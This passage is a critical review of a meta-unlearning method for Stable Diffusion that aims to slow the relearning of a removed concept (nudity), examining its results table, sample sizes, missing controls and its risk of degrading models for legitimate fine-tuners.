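If LTU's forget loss were negative cross-entropy, its trial step would add the same product, even though the step is meant to protect retained data. This is consistent because when a forgetting step helps the retained data, a step in the opposite direction hurts it.

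The two aims part at the next order. LTU's trial loss includes the curvature damage that a forgetting step does to retained data, so it favours weights where the retain loss is flat in that direction. In Gao and colleagues' objective, the corresponding term has a minus sign,

$$-\frac{\zeta\tau^2}{2}\,\nabla L_{\text{rel}}^{\top}H_r\nabla L_{\text{rel}},$$

so the deterrent favours weights where the retain loss curves sharply. Sharp curvature works both ways, so it would also make any further forgetting in that direction more damaging.

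### Slower relearning, from a lower starting point

The main experiments remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Gao and colleagues add the meta-objective to four existing methods. ESD trains the model to steer away from the concept, and SDD trains it to respond to the concept as it would to an empty prompt. UCE edits the attention weights with a closed-form solution, and RECE repeats that edit for prompts that still produce the concept. The table gives the percentage of test images that a detector flags as nude, first for each method alone and then with the meta-objective. For the original model, the detector flags 97.18%.

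| Method | Before further training | After 300 steps on the removed concept | After 300 steps on unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, weak | 6.34 / 0.00 | 34.51 / 26.06 | 14.79 / 4.23 |
| ESD, strong | 3.52 / 0.00 | 33.80 / 26.76 | 6.34 / 2.82 |
| ESD, strong, all weights | 6.34 / 0.00 | 55.63 / 33.10 | 14.79 / 5.63 |
| SDD | 1.41 / 0.00 | 54.23 / 48.59 | 18.31 / 7.75 |
| UCE | 16.90 / 1.41 | 36.62 / 25.35 | 26.76 / 4.23 |
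| RECE | 4.93 / 4.23 | 22.54 / 13.38 | 7.75 / 5.63 |

The meta-objective gives a lower score in every cell, and the benefit is largest early on. With ESD on all weights, 50 training steps on the removed concept bring the score to 32.39% without the meta-objective and to only 2.11% with it. By 300 steps, the score with the meta-objective has risen to 33.10%, so the method delays relearning but doesn't prevent it.

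Part of the benefit comes from additional forgetting, because the term $-L_{\text{rel}}$ is itself an unlearning loss. Most of the models trained with it start relearning from a lower score. With UCE, the score rises during relearning by 19.72 points without the meta-objective and by 23.94 points with it, so the whole advantage at 300 steps existed before relearning began. RECE is the best evidence for resistance to relearning, because its two versions start less than a point apart and end nine points apart. The paper doesn't include the natural control, which would use the same extra updates for ordinary forgetting.

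The samples are also small. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/142, so each one presumably comes from 142 images. The 5.64-point difference for SDD would then correspond to eight images.

With the strong version of ESD, the score after relearning rose from 26.76% with one simulated step to 32.39% with five, close to the 33.80% of the method without any meta-objective. This is surprising because one would expect several steps to imitate real relearning better than one.

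General image quality, measured by FID on ordinary captions, became slightly worse with four of the six methods, by at most 1.61 points, and improved with the other two. Gao and colleagues also removed two cartoon characters and two painters' styles from a larger model, SDXL, but show these results only as sample images.

### Does the benign knowledge collapse?

The paper gives little evidence for its most striking claim, that relearning the removed concept makes related benign knowledge "self-destruct". Gao and colleagues report that the gradient product trended downward while they prepared a model with UCE, but the values were so noisy that they had to fit a line to show the trend. They also optimised only one attention layer for this measurement.

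The direct evidence is a series of images that a UCE model generated for the word "woman" during its first 12 steps of relearning. After one step, the image has no human features. Over the next steps, the model gets better at drawing women again, though the quality stays fairly low. The collapse therefore began to reverse almost at once, while the relearning runs in the table continue for 300 steps. This recovery is to be expected, because images of the removed concept also show what a woman looks like, and training on them rebuilds both concepts. Retain loss or FID after relearning would show whether the damage lasts or spreads beyond this word, but Gao and colleagues report neither.

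The experiments also do not show that the collapse slows relearning. The slower relearning could come entirely from the deeper forgetting and the flatter loss. Setting $\zeta = 0$ would test this, because it would remove the reward for damaging retained images and leave the rest of the objective in place. The reported ablations vary the weight of the meta-objective, the optimiser and the number of simulated steps, but not $\zeta$.

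If the deterrent works, it will also degrade the model for some people who fine-tune it for legitimate reasons. A fine-tuning step along a gradient $g_b$ changes the retain loss by about $-\tau\,g_b\cdot\nabla L_r$. The meta-objective pushes $\nabla L_r$ to point opposite to the gradient of the removed concept, so training on any data with a similar gradient will raise the retain loss similarly.

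Gao and colleagues tested fine-tuning on harmless images. Image quality held up, and the removed concept returned less often than in the ordinary unlearned models. But the images showed dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees, which have little in common with nudity. By their own account, the benign concept most entangled with nudity is something like skin. A much better test would be to fine-tune the model on portraits, as a photographer might, or on pictures of skin conditions, as a hospital might. These users are the most likely to set off the collapse by accident, and they would have no obvious way of telling why their model had got worse.
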